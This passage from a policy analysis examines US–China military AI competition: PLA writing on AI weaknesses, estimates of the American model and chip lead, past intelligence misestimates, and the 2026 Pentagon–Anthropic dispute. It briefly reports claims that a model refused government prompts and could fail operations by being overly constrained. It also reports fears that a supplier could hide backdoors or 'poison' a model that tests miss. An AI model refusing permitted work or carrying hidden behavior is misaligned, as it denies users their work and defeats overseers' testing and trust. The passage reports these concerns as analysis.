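Before the recent purges, Bresnick looked for Chinese doubts about military AI in 130 journal articles from 2020 to 2022. He focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to it. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of these, defense industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12.

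Most of the experts thought the United States was ahead in military use of AI. Authors at Tsinghua University, one of China's best, wrote that Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers perhaps an overstatement. Other complaints were more concrete:

- Some military data existed only on paper, according to researchers at a naval academy.
- China had not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises were too mild to produce realistic training data.
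- Underwater sensors weren't good enough, and drones couldn't always send their data back in real time.
- The PLA lacked common standards for collecting data and for testing intelligent weapons.

Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they were bound to sound gloomier than the other 71 and are not a representative sample of opinion. He also treated recommendations as signs of a weakness, since openly criticizing the PLA can damage a career. Many of the writers had no access to secret programs, and some stood to gain from pessimism. The vice chairman of a sensor industry association, for example, wrote that Chinese sensors lagged well behind the best foreign ones, then asked for a policy to fund companies that develop sensors.

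The articles are also old. The last appeared a month after ChatGPT's release, and Chinese language models have improved greatly since. More recent reviews find many of the same worries. For *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) read more than 370 PLA Daily articles and found both high hopes for AI and warnings about malfunctions, biased data and enemy manipulation.

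Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025. The articles' writers still reported a shortage of real-world data, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. They worried about AI hallucinations, hidden backdoors and "information cocoons", in which commanders overlook whatever the software doesn't show them. They also thought many officers understood AI too poorly to use it well. One wrote in PLA Daily that AI is like a violin because even a good one depends on the person playing it. The writers' proposed remedies included synthetic data, standard AI courses and temporary postings to civilian projects.

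The same review has some evidence of progress. Army, navy and air force units reported using AI to manage warehouses. In January 2026, state television showed researchers testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones. The PLA hopes above all that AI will speed up decisions in combat, but Wang and colleagues found only conceptual discussion of this. They could often read only the abstracts of journal articles. They also don't give an overall Chinese verdict on who is ahead, so there is no recent equivalent of Bresnick's finding on that point.

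The later review also found little discussion of escalation, whereas most of the scholars Bresnick cites worried that AI could upset strategic stability. This difference may come from the searches rather than from the PLA becoming less cautious. Bresnick looked for articles that paired AI with terms such as "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", while most of the journals in the later review are technical. The November 2026 article included a whole passage on arms races and loss of control.

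### Fear of an American lead

Bresnick found that while Americans worried that China had overtaken them, Chinese experts worried about catching up. The November article on China Military Online lists competition among the drivers of military AI. It says, as American officials could, that countries are trying to seize the initiative and avoid an obvious gap in capability.

The most serious Chinese fear concerns nuclear weapons. China can retaliate against an American first strike only if some of its missiles survive. *China and AI-Military Integration* (Yuan 2026) explains that Chinese analysts worry American AI could find China's launchers on land and at sea, and that better missile defenses could stop the surviving missiles. Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when a state could not safely fall behind, and a country that might lose its ability to retaliate is close to that position.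 A large American lead in this area could therefore make China more desperate rather than more restrained.

After Google abandoned its promise not to work on weapons in early 2025, an official PLA social media account called the decision a danger to the world and warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box". Wang and colleagues also quote researchers at the National University of Defense Technology who fear that autonomous weapons would make it easier for an unnamed "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. Some of this is propaganda from a military that is developing autonomous weapons itself. But if even part of the fear is real, removing American limits to stay ahead of China gives Chinese officers another reason to speed up their own work.

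Yuan judges that China hasn't overtaken the United States in military AI but is quickly narrowing the gap. One of the two sources Yuan cites for this is the study of Chinese award notices, which counts contracts but doesn't measure the gap.

### A fast rival or a distrustful one

Readers who see China as a fast-moving rival can point to Xi's personal interest, the range of Chinese research and the drone tests. The growth in PLA Daily's coverage is weaker support, because a newspaper can print more about AI whenever its owners ask. PLA Daily's own *军规先于算法* ("Military rules before algorithms", 2026) argues that a technical advantage doesn't automatically turn into combat power. Muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons changed war through organization, tactics and command. A lead in AI models is likewise different from a lead in integrating them into the military.

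The texts more directly support the opposite reading, that the PLA distrusts its data, its officers and its machines. This doesn't necessarily mean the PLA is slow to adopt AI. Bresnick notes that the American military seems to face many of the same problems with data and trustworthy AI, and a military that discusses its faults in print may be better at fixing them. Distrust can also either speed up or delay adoption, because a leader who doubts his officers has a reason to buy decision-support systems sooner, while officers who doubt the software have a reason to test it longer or ignore its advice.

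The PLA's progress is therefore likely to be uneven. It could advance quickly where sensors supply the data, as in target recognition and undersea tracking, and that alone would be dangerous for American ships and submarines. Software for headquarters will probably take longer, because it depends more on honest reports and on officers who know when to overrule it. American officials who cite China to justify haste often have headquarters software in mind, yet Chinese writing offers the least evidence of working systems of that kind. Secrecy may partly explain why there is so little evidence, since the PLA has good reason to hide how its commanders would make decisions in a war.

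## How large the American lead is, and how well such leads are estimated

American officials who worry about losing the AI race usually have a lead of about six months in mind. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (August 2026) reported that American experts put China "perhaps six months or less" behind in developing the most advanced models, and probably years behind in making advanced chips. Neither estimate covers how well the armed forces have integrated AI. A lead there would matter more in a war, but there doesn't seem to be a verifiable public estimate of it.

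### Models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the model lead with a method from educational testing, treating models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions (CAISI, 2026). Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and approaches 100% as ability rises further above difficulty. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the results. It can then find an American model with about the same ability as a Chinese one and count the months between their releases.

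By this method, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI tested in April 2026, was about eight months behind. It scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model has an even chance.

The estimated lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked only about two months behind. It scored 97% on one set of contest mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5. But on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably the better guide. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also puts open-weight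 models further behind on private tests (eight to ten months) than on public ones (four to six months).

Some estimates give the lead as a percentage. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Stanford report that put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's early in 2026. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, gave a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record". These figures are hard to interpret, because on a test where every good model scores above 95%, a year of progress may add only two or three points.

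Several newer measurements of the lead are in months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the company formerly called Zhipu. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the same model's hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarized a comparison that included GLM-5.2's successor.

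| Chinese model | Type of test | Closest American model | Gap | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | General | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | General | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Long simulated attacks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months | AISI |
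| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | Between GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 6 to 7 months | Mantell and Stewart |

The last row counts back from October rather than from GLM-5.3's release, which makes the gap look slightly longer. Six months is therefore a reasonable summary, with a range of four to eight.

The gap has both narrowed and widened. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* reports that the gap in index points fell from about 26 in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A straight-line projection from those two figures would have had China overtaking the United States within weeks, but the gap grew to about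 9 by November 2025.

The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee claim that the assumed six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. They mainly cite a September report from an American developer that Zhipu's newest model could build complete exploits (programs that use software flaws to attack a system) about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. But the Homeland Security Committee dates Mythos Preview to five months earlier, so this example shortens the lead only from six months to five. The committees' argument about the consequences is stronger, because anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards. A five-month lead in hacking may be too short to repair the software that the next Chinese model will be able to attack.

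An average lead in months can also hide an ability that one side lacks. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot AI's newest model on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. But in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a small simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

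### Chips

The chip lead is much larger. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. AI chips need this fast memory, and a shortage of it limits how many Huawei can make. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two figures puts Nvidia's total output of computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

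The gap is also several years long. Huawei is limited to 5-to-7-nanometer-class manufacturing processes. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips, brought such processes into mass production in 2018 and 2020. So part of the American lead is Taiwan's, and it could disappear in a war over Taiwan, which is the war American planners worry about most.

China has far more computing power than Huawei's output implies, because it also buys foreign chips. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to China and 72% to the United States, about seven times as much, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. American export policy could change that ratio quickly. CFR estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself before 2028 or 2029.

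A lead in chips does not carry over directly to the battlefield. Training a frontier model takes far more chips than running a finished one. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a single data center in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, which would be enough to run models for a great many military users. A shortage of chips limits how fast China can build better models and how many copies it can run at once, but it doesn't prevent the PLA from using existing models.

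### Military systems in use

The best evidence of an American integration lead is the Maven Smart System, which has facilitated strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, according to Toh and Mullins. American officers have therefore used it under pressure, when mistakes had real consequences, and can use what they learned to improve it. GenAI.mil has about 1.7 million users, though many use it for office work. In August, the National Security Agency was also testing whether Anthropic's Mythos model could break into well-protected foreign networks. If it can, a lead in models could become a military advantage almost at once, since the agency needs little besides the model and people who know how to use it.

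There is nothing comparable on the public record for China. The findings officials cite from the Pentagon's 2025 report to Congress concern China's progress, not systems in service. The TB-001 drone is in service, and some Chinese units use AI to manage warehouses, but the software for commanders appears mainly in tenders and articles.

On this evidence the United States leads in integration, perhaps by years in targeting software. But far more is public about American systems than Chinese ones, so it is hard to tell from Washington whether the American lead is large or China has kept a similar system secret. Palantir advertises Maven, Congress asks about it and journalists write books about it, while the PLA has every reason to hide any equivalent. The PLA also hasn't fought a war in which outsiders could see such a system at work.

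### How fielding time changes the lead

A country can be ahead in models and still be second to put them to military use. If China matches a new American model after six months and the PLA takes three more to field its version, China has the capability in month nine. The United States is then three months behind if the Pentagon takes twelve months to field the original, and eight months ahead if the Pentagon takes one.

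The calculation is the model lead, plus the PLA's fielding time, minus the Pentagon's. The table keeps the PLA at three months and uses the range of model leads measured in 2026:

| Model lead | Pentagon takes 12 months | Pentagon takes 6 months | Pentagon takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | China first by 5 | US first by 1 | US first by 6 |
| 6 months | China first by 3 | US first by 3 | US first by 8 |
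| 8 months | China first by 1 | US first by 5 | US first by 10 |

The highest and lowest estimates of the American lead in AI models differ by four months. Cutting the Pentagon's fielding time from twelve months to one would save eleven months. This is a serious argument for Hegseth's 30-day rule, and a better one than the general claim that China is catching up.

The Pentagon can already be that quick in some cases. *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* reports an official's statement that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Google's Gemini within four days of its commercial release. But the official was defending the Pentagon's speed, and Gemini was already on GenAI.mil. Getting a new supplier's model onto a military network has taken many months. The three-month figure for the PLA is only an assumption. If the PLA also took twelve months, the United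 States would stay six months ahead without speeding up.

The example treats fielding as a single delay, but some parts of that delay are more useful than others. Suppose the Pentagon's twelve months consist of four months of useful testing and eight months of waiting for approvals. If it removed only the waiting, it would field the model in month four, which is five months before China. Skipping the tests as well would add up to four months to the lead, but troops would then be the first to discover the model's faults. The example therefore supports cutting the wait for approvals much more strongly than cutting tests.

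This measure also leaves out training. A model counts as fielded here on the day soldiers can log in, but a staff that has used an older model for a year may do better than one that received a newer model last week. Such experience probably favors the United States at present, and its value is a reason not to change a headquarters' software every month.

The newest model matters more for some tasks than for others. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that recent Chinese models handle about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the American cost. Frontier American models keep an advantage on the hardest work. A military might hardly notice being six months behind when summarizing reports or planning deliveries, but the same lag could matter a great deal in hacking, where one side may find a flaw that the other side's model misses.

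### How much of the Chinese progress is copied

Chinese companies have stayed about six months behind American ones with a seventh of the American share of new computing power. In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency offered an explanation when they accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models through distillation. In distillation, Just Security explains, developers train a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The technique is common and often legitimate, but the agencies object to companies getting the teacher's answers by deception. CyberScoop quotes them as calling these campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies also think the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to Defense One's *China is trying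 to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

The most detailed public numbers are Anthropic's, as reported by SCSP. Anthropic attributes at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. Alibaba accounts for 28.8 million of them, MiniMax for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These are Anthropic's own counts of its competitors' behavior, and nobody outside the company has verified them, but they are specific enough that it is hard to believe nothing happened.

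It is unclear how much the copying helped. The agencies wrote of billions of tokens (the pieces of words that language models process), while DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, so copied answers are a tiny part of the training material. But in the last stages of training, a small set of good worked solutions can teach a model a lot about reasoning. Chinese engineers have also made advances of their own. Brendan Burke, a chip analyst, told Osmonbekov that they made attention, the calculation by which a model relates each piece of text to the others, about ten times as efficient. He thinks the chip shortage pushed them to do it. SCSP accepts that benchmark scores can't separate such gains from the effects of copying.

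Anthropic didn't release Mythos Preview generally, so Chinese companies had little chance to copy its answers. Five months later, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu reportedly matched it at building exploits. Zhipu could still have copied other American models of similar ability, but the case suggests that keeping the best model private delays competitors by months rather than years.

If China keeps up mainly by copying, it will find it hard to overtake the United States, because its models depend on learning from American models' answers. That makes the fear of China suddenly pulling ahead less plausible. But each new American release also gives China better material to copy, so building models faster doesn't necessarily lengthen the American lead, though blocking the copying might. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November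 that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If the gap grows that much while China's chip supply stays about the same, the agencies' explanation will look much stronger.

### How earlier estimates turned out

CIA Director John Ratcliffe recently described AI's capabilities as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". His agency's first attempt to estimate a nuclear lead was off by almost four years. In 1948 and 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, and in mid-1950 at the earliest. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949. Three weeks later, before all of its analysts had learned of the test, the CIA issued another report with the same 1953 date.

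The estimators had relied too much on what they knew about uranium. They believed the Soviet Union was short of ore, but it found enough in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. Soviet scientists also had detailed plans from spies in the American project and built a close copy of the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. General Leslie Groves, who had run that project and believed in secrecy and in buying up the world's ore, had expected the American monopoly to last much longer, perhaps 20 years. A long monopoly also suited the Truman administration, which was cutting the defense budget.

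In the 1950s, Americans made the opposite error and overestimated the Soviet bomber force. At an air show in 1955, the Soviets flew the same few bombers past more than once, and American observers mistook them for a larger fleet. Intelligence estimates soon predicted several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960. The Air Force, which wanted more B-52s, gave the highest estimates, and in 1956 Congress added about $900 million to its budget. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet bases that summer and found far fewer bombers than expected.

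The missile gap followed the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957. In February 1960, the official estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

| What the United States estimated | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Most probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
| Soviet heavy bombers, about 1960 | Several hundred | Fewer than 200 |
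| Soviet intercontinental missiles, mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | About 4 |

Many people benefited from the fear of a missile gap. The Air Force and its contractors wanted to build missiles, and John F. Kennedy used the gap in his 1960 campaign against the party in power. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, to look stronger than he was. The Army and Navy also had an interest, since they competed with the Air Force for money. By mid-1961 they correctly thought the Soviets had only a few missiles, while the Air Force still thought they had about 120.

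The analysts based their estimates on how many missiles Soviet factories could build. They assumed the leadership would build that many, but it had decided to wait for a better design. People make a similar inference from the PLA's purchase requests. Discovering the real American lead did not calm everyone down. Kennedy's government went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and in 1962 Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness. His move looks a lot like the laggard's gamble in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

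In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would likely match American models that year. China didn't, at least on Epoch AI's index, where every model at the frontier was still American in December. The gap had been at its smallest when R1 was released, a few months before the forecast. The commentary's main point, that the lasting American advantage was in computing power, has held up better.

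People's interests push current estimates of the lead both up and down. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, its parent agency, NIST, issued a statement in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". He was promoting American technology to buyers. A small estimate is more useful to people who want faster adoption or stricter controls. Khanna (2026), a letter from a Democratic congressman who wants CAISI to study Chinese models more closely, puts the lead at "potentially only 3-6 months". American AI companies benefit from both kinds of estimate, since a large lead helps sales and a small one helps them ask for government support.

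These interests do limited damage to estimates of the lead in models, because the evidence is public. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and test it, and estimates from the American and British governments, Epoch AI and independent analysts differ by only a few months. Outsiders could not test Soviet missiles this way. The PLA's use of AI is even harder to observe than those missiles were, so officials can exaggerate it or play it down with little risk of being contradicted.

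## The dispute over limits on military use of Anthropic's models

In early 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its model Claude. The limits barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software kills without a human decision. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. This is a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from government contracts. Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and two courts have since reached opposite conclusions. The court records contain internal emails and memoranda, so they are better evidence of officials' motives than a strategy paper.

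### How the negotiations broke down

Judge Rita Lin heard one of the cases in San Francisco, and her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always ruled out the two uses above. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

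For two years, officials did not treat the limits as a danger. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company one of its four $200 million agreements.

That fall, the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael from December 4 to March 4. Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract presumably left Michael less room to compromise. The disagreement also became public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous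 weapons, and journalists reported on the talks, citing unnamed sources.

On February 24, Amodei met Hegseth. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

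Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give Hegseth the access he wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

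The legal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment the following Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On March 4, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

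### The Pentagon's case

The officials' main argument was about authority. Lin summarized their position in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* as being that the Pentagon, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. A company also can't foresee every situation in a war, so a limit that is sensible in most cases could be disastrous in one. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, a commander under attack might have had to wait for the company to respond.

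The government also argued that Claude might fail the military in wartime. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, the appeals court noted that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The government repeatedly cited Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

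Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If tests can't reveal everything about a model, the buyer has to trust its maker, and officials said they no longer trusted Anthropic. They were concerned, according to Lawfare, that the company had built undisclosed guardrails into its products. Some of the distrust came from a conversation in which an Anthropic executive questioned a vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

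The argument about authority is strong, but the evidence that Claude could fail in wartime weakened under scrutiny. On March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic could shut off or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered no evidence against this. A week later Michael no longer made the claim, and government lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

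The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. This reduces the danger, but tests can miss a hidden behavior in any supplier's model. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other models whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the only reason left for singling out Anthropic was distrust of the company.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It opposed using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because Claude couldn't yet do it reliably, and a mistake could kill people. In an email of January 15, Amodei wrote that the proposed limits came from understanding how the models behave and fail, not from "second-guessing" the Pentagon's operational expertise. Anthropic probably knows more than military officers about when Claude makes mistakes, even though they know far more about war.

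Anthropic justified the surveillance limit by arguing that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of records of people's purchases, travel and phone use. Without AI, it could study only a few of those people closely, but with a model it could profile all of them. Each step might be legal, in which case an "any lawful use" clause would permit the result. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

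Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's repeated offers to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, since a company that won't sell its product for one purpose doesn't stop the customer from buying elsewhere. But the Pentagon had no other frontier model on its classified networks, so Anthropic's limits would have worked much like a veto there until it installed one. Each side may have been right on its main point, since elected officials can have the authority to set military policy while Claude is still unfit for autonomous weapons.

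### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the two designations rest on separate laws. Congress included the older one, Section 3252, in the defense authorization act for 2011, when it worried that global supply chains had exposed military networks to attack. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Hegseth also used Section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". Under the 2018 law, an excluded company challenges the decision directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on March 9.

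| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Judge Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Date of ruling | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Why Hegseth acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Evidence of a risk | Nothing specific to Anthropic except distrust | "Ample support" |
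| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Prompt and fair |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. Her test required Anthropic to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. Michael's memorandum weakened the government's case on motive, because he wrote that the risk had risen partly as Anthropic acted "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

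Government lawyers replied that Anthropic would have received the same designation if it had refused in private, but Lin did not accept this. She wrote that the government's conduct was not consistent with a real fear of sabotage. The limits had been in place for two years without any recorded concern about the supply chain. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential, and after the designation Michael had thought a deal was close. In April, White House officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos.

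She also found that the designation did not meet the standards of Section 3252. Sabotage is covert, while Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. Hegseth had not told Congress which milder measures he had considered, as the law requires. The Pentagon's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The government conceded that no statute authorized the ban on contractors' commercial dealings with the company. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers and stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

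The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. In that ruling, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the risk of a court managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that unpredictable AI and a distrusted vendor were reason enough to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

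Katsas wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. In a passage that Reuters quoted in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he took seriously the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. He held that the president and the secretary must decide how to balance such risks.

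Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic fell within the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the May hearing she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and Biden appointed Lin, but Henderson is also a Republican appointee, so the judges did not split neatly by party.

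The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Lin also ruled on a government-wide ban and a ban on dealings with contractors, both of which went far beyond protecting military networks. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain. Such an exclusion is closer to an ordinary choice of supplier, although Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon relied on a rarely used statute instead of ordinary procurement channels.

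The courts disagree about why Hegseth acted. Amodei refused the contract term and criticized it publicly in the same statement, so the timing doesn't show which one prompted him. In April, the D.C. Circuit named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But the government conceded to Lin that it feared Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed, so by its own reasoning, accepting the term on February 27 would not have removed the risk. Both motives were probably present. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but the public criticism better explains why it punished Anthropic so severely.

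The appeals ruling matters to companies that have never dealt with Claude. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain what counts as a supply-chain risk. Under the ruling, a supplier that insists on a safety term may lose more than the contract it was negotiating.

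### What remains in force

As of late November 2026, the designation under the 2018 law still stood, so neither the Pentagon nor its contractors could build Claude into the department's information systems. Lin ruled against the other designation, Trump's ban, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, so contractors could keep using Claude in the rest of their business. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department had already conceded to Lin that even the designation she later rejected would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, or from using it under a general license to write software for a military system.

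On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that the company warned the government could punish others for refusing Pentagon demands.

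The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed pro-executive rulings. Three reversals are weak evidence unless we know how many similar rulings the full court left alone. In the San Francisco case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

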